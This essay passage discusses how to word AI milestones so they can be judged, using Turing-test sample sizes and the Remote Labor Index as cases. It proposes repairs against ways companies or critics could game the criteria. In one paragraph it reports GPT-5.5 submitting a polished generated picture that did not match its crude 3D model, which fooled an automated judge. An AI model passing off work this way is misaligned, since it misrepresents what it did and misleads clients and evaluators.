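The formula assumes that the games are independent, but they are not if each judge plays several, because a suspicious judge may be suspicious in every game. If each judge plays m games and the correlation between the same judge's verdicts is r, the number of games must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With four games per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so 620 games become about 806.

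If the milestone is that judges do no better than guessing, the test only has to rule out a low win rate. If the milestone is that judges cannot tell the machine from a person at all, the test must also rule out a win rate above 55%, because a machine that wins 73% of its games is recognisably different from people. A machine with a true win rate of 50% can then fail in two ways, so the test needs about 860 games to keep that machine's chance of passing at 80%.

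Turing's comparison with men who pose as women requires even more games, because both the machine's success rate and the men's have to be measured. If both are near 50% and the limit is again five percentage points, the designers need about 1,240 games of each kind. Temtsin and colleagues played 37 of each, which was plenty for a machine that won only once but would be far too few for one whose success rate was close to the men's.

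Each game occupies a judge and a human partner, so 620 games take 310 hours of people's time if each lasts 15 minutes, and 2,480 hours if each lasts two hours. A designer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between longer games, which test the machine more thoroughly, and more games, which give a more precise result. The designer should choose before seeing how the machine does.

### Measuring remote work

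A milestone about remote work needs a definite set of tasks. *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, a question on Manifold, requires that by 1 January 2027 AI has fully automated every remote job that does not legally need a human. One job that still needed a human illustrator would make the answer "no", so people would learn almost nothing from that answer about how much work AI can do.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a better starting point. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished projects, mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The system's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects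 on which most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

Manus, the best system in October 2025, scored 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

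Part of the early rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably came from a more generous set-up rather than better models. In 2025 the systems spent an average of $2.34 on each project and never more than $30. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each draft until it accepted the draft or the budget ran out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that the November result alone establishes that the model can handle "previously impossible tasks". This is mostly fair if Anthropic tested both models under the same conditions, because Fable 5.2 must then have completed at least 20% of the projects that Opus 5.5 did not. "Impossible" is a little too strong, because some of those projects might have been completed with another model or a larger budget.

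### Attacking a first draft

A first draft of the milestone might be "By the end of 2028, AI will score 50% on the Remote Labor Index." Fifty percent seems a natural threshold because a freelancer exactly as good as the original one should do the better job about half the time. The table applies the ten moves from the previous section to this draft.

| Move | How someone could use it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
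| Prediction as criterion | Forecasters expected 40%, so a company counts 40% as success | Keep forecasts out of the criterion |
| New definition, same word | "Remote work" comes to mean only coding, or every office job | Define it as a fixed list of projects |
| Threshold | A company says that 45% is near enough; a critic demands 100% | Set the threshold relative to other freelancers' measured score |
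| Nearly right or on time | 49.6% becomes 50%, or a model from 2029 counts | Forbid rounding and set a date for the system's release |
| Human comparison | A company hires beginners; a critic hires the best in the trade | Fix the freelancers' qualifications and pay |
| Conditions | Evaluators have two minutes for each project, or know which work is the machine's | Fix the time and hide who did the work |
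| Test set-up | A company submits the best of 100 attempts | Allow one submission, with a limit on its cost |
| From score to ability | A company says that AI can do any remote job | List the kinds of work that the test leaves out |
| Pooled results | One model does the animations and another the floor plans | Fix one configuration for all the projects |
| Claimant judges | The company grades its own system | Have an outside panel run the test |

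The human comparison needs the most revision because RLI does not measure how a second freelancer would score. Since a tie counts as a success, an equally good freelancer might score well above 50%. But the freelancers chose which past projects to offer and may have picked their best, which would be hard for another professional to match. The evaluators also know which work is the AI's and have learned to look for typical AI mistakes. The score that corresponds to human level is therefore unknown, and 41.3% may be closer to it or further from it than it looks.

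The remedy is to hire more freelancers, give them the same briefs and mix their work with the machine's. The freelancers charged about $144,000 for the original projects, so a second set would cost roughly the same. That is more than the $36,000 a company would spend on the whole test if its own system cost $150 a project, but it is not prohibitive.

Such a comparison on the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private could reliably rule out a shortfall of about 12 percentage points, if both sides succeed about half the time and their results are independent. It could probably rule out a slightly smaller shortfall, because both sides tend to fail on the same difficult projects. Ruling out a shortfall of five points would take about 1,240 projects, five times as many as the index contains.

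The evaluators need checking too. Mazeika and colleagues report that they agreed 94.4% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But when almost every submission is bad, evaluators can agree without judging well. Two who each accepted 2.5% of submissions at random would agree

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

of the time. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, random agreement would be only about 52%, so a new measurement would say much more about the evaluators. The researchers themselves expect agreement to fall as the machines' work improves.

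They also rechecked every AI success but only 50 of the other results. They found no mistakes in those 50, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. The best score in 2025 could therefore have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. A fair test would recheck successes and failures at the same rate.

Automated judges can't yet replace human evaluators in deciding whether a milestone has been reached. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older models, but it scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% where human evaluators gave 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that the picture did not show, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

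### The repaired wording

With these repairs, the milestone might read as follows:

> By 31 December 2028, a company puts on sale an AI system that completes the 230 private projects of the October 2025 Remote Labor Index about as well as freelancers do. The company fixes one configuration before the test, and the system makes one submission for each project, without human help and at no more than the original freelancer's price. New freelancers with at least 2,000 hours of paid experience on Upwork do the same projects for the original price, without using generative AI. Three evaluators who do not know whose work they are judging spend up to an hour on each submission and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the original freelancer's work. Unfinished projects count as failures. The system succeeds if the unrounded results rule out, at the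 one-sided 5% level, a success rate more than 12 percentage points below the new freelancers'. A panel of three academics without financial ties to AI companies runs the test by 30 June 2029, and the national statistical society replaces any member who leaves. If the panel finds that the projects have leaked or are no longer available, the milestone lapses without a verdict. Success would show that AI can do self-contained freelance projects of these kinds, but not that it can replace freelancers, deal with clients or work in a team.

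"A reasonable client" still calls for judgement, but the wording now passes the clairvoyance test, because the clairvoyant can foresee how the three evaluators will vote.

The rule about unfinished projects comes from a real case. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, this covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The final score was 15.8%, so Fable 5 would have met a 16% threshold when the first score was announced but missed it on the final one.

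Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* handles some of these problems differently. It counts only scores published by the index's two developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, so a company's launch table would not settle it. Eli Lifland is the final judge, and he may include a model released in 2026 but tested later. If the developers release a new version of similar scope, the question will be resolved using that version. This lets the question outlast the current version, but a harder version would raise the standard for everyone without anyone having decided to raise it. The repaired milestone could instead lapse.

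Manifold also requires the machine to cost no more than human workers would, and specifies how to calculate this. If the machine completes 40% of the projects, its budget is the human cost of the cheapest 40%, plus the cost of the most expensive project in that group for each failure. Without such a method, "no more than a human would cost" is ambiguous. For example, a budget of $150 for each of 240 projects adds up to a quarter of what the freelancers charged in total, but $150 is more than some of them charged for a single project.

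Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* has much shorter criteria, which rely on one leaderboard at one web address. They are easier to read and will work if the leaderboard remains available.

### What precise wording costs

The original claim had eight words and the repaired one has well over 200. Few people will read the longer version, and headline writers will shorten it to something like the original. It helps to make the title match the conditions, as Metaculus asks authors to do. For example, "AI matches freelancers on 230 test projects" would be accurate, though less exciting.

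Making a task more precise also makes it less like what people wanted to know about. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves clients or teams, which would probably have been hard for AI, and content writing, because AI could already do many such projects. The first exclusion probably raises the score and the second lowers it, so the score could be too high or too low as an estimate for remote work in general. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on RLI and two similar tests to rise as AI becomes more useful in practice. They also warn that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could automate whole professions.

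A system may also meet a criterion in a way its author did not foresee. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for AI forecasters, calls these ways "trivial pathways" and lists them among the common ways questions fail. For example, a company that had never seen the private projects could train a model on thousands of similar Upwork projects. This would not break the repaired milestone's rules, and the result would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could learn an unfamiliar job.

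Precise criteria also become outdated. By 2028, it may be hard to find freelancers who work without generative AI, and those who do may no longer be typical. Kurzweil faced the same problem when he wrote the rules of his bet with Kapor. The rules exclude people who get help from an external computer and define "human" as the word was understood in 2001. This keeps the comparison fixed, but readers may eventually care more about how machines compare with the people of their own time.

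In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), AI researcher Andrew Ng argues against using any fixed task, because developers end up tuning their models to any published test. He proposes that a judge design several days of work for a machine or a skilled professional, such as training for a call centre and then taking calls. Neither would know the task in advance, and the machine would pass if it did as well as the professional.

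Ng's test protects well against leaks and trivial pathways, and it tests learning on the job, which RLI does not. But Ng does not say how many judges or tasks to use, or who chooses the judges. A machine that passes a call-centre task may fail a bookkeeping one, so a company could look for a judge likely to set a task its machine can do, and a critic could look for one likely to set a task it can't. An outside body could prevent this by writing a few hundred tasks, keeping them secret and drawing some at random on the day of the test.

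### Levels, several indicators and panels

A milestone can be worded as a scale instead of a single pass mark. A percentage or a set of levels shows progress below the threshold and avoids arguments over whether 49.6% is a success. For example, Manifold's question on the best RLI score divides the possible results into nine ranges. Its traders at one point gave only an 11% chance to the range from 40% to 50%, which contains Fable 5.2's score, so they can see that progress surprised them and by roughly how much.

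However, people can still announce a milestone when a scale exists. Brockman and Huang did so without using DeepMind's levels of AGI. Scales are also of little use for contracts and bets, which require a yes-or-no answer.

Using several indicators makes it harder for one flawed test to decide whether a milestone has been reached. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, but its result is a good reason not to treat Fable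 5.2's 41.3% on RLI as proof that the model could hold down a job.

More indicators also give people more to choose from afterwards, so the milestone has to say how they combine. Suppose that a system truly is at human level and has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests. It would pass all five only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

of the time, but at least four of the five about 74% of the time. A rule that demands every test will therefore fail many systems that deserve to pass.

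The remaining option is to let a panel judge whether a result meets the spirit of the milestone. *Systematizing epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating principles along with a procedure for settling details as they come up. Detailed rules can give a silly answer. For example, a question on whether the Senate will pass a bill with a certain number is clear, but the answer is "no" if the same text passes as part of another bill.

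A little evidence suggests that panels can work. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that near the deadline it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant" or as "regularly" selling something, and that an arbiter clarified the terms and settled the dispute. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each project but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They got better results by asking evaluators for an overall judgement.

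Neither case involved much money or a company's reputation, and the people concerned had agreed to accept the decision. A panel ruling on AGI would face far more pressure, and its members would probably disagree from the start about the spirit of the milestone. The safest arrangement is probably to write detailed rules for everything the author can foresee, state the milestone's purpose in a sentence or two, and have a panel named in advance apply that purpose only where the rules don't cover the case.

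Authors can test a milestone's wording with little effort before they publish it. They can invent a dozen results, including awkward ones such as an unfinished test or a score just below the threshold, and ask ten people who disagree about AI to judge independently whether each one meets the milestone. If their answers differ on a result, the wording still has a gap there.
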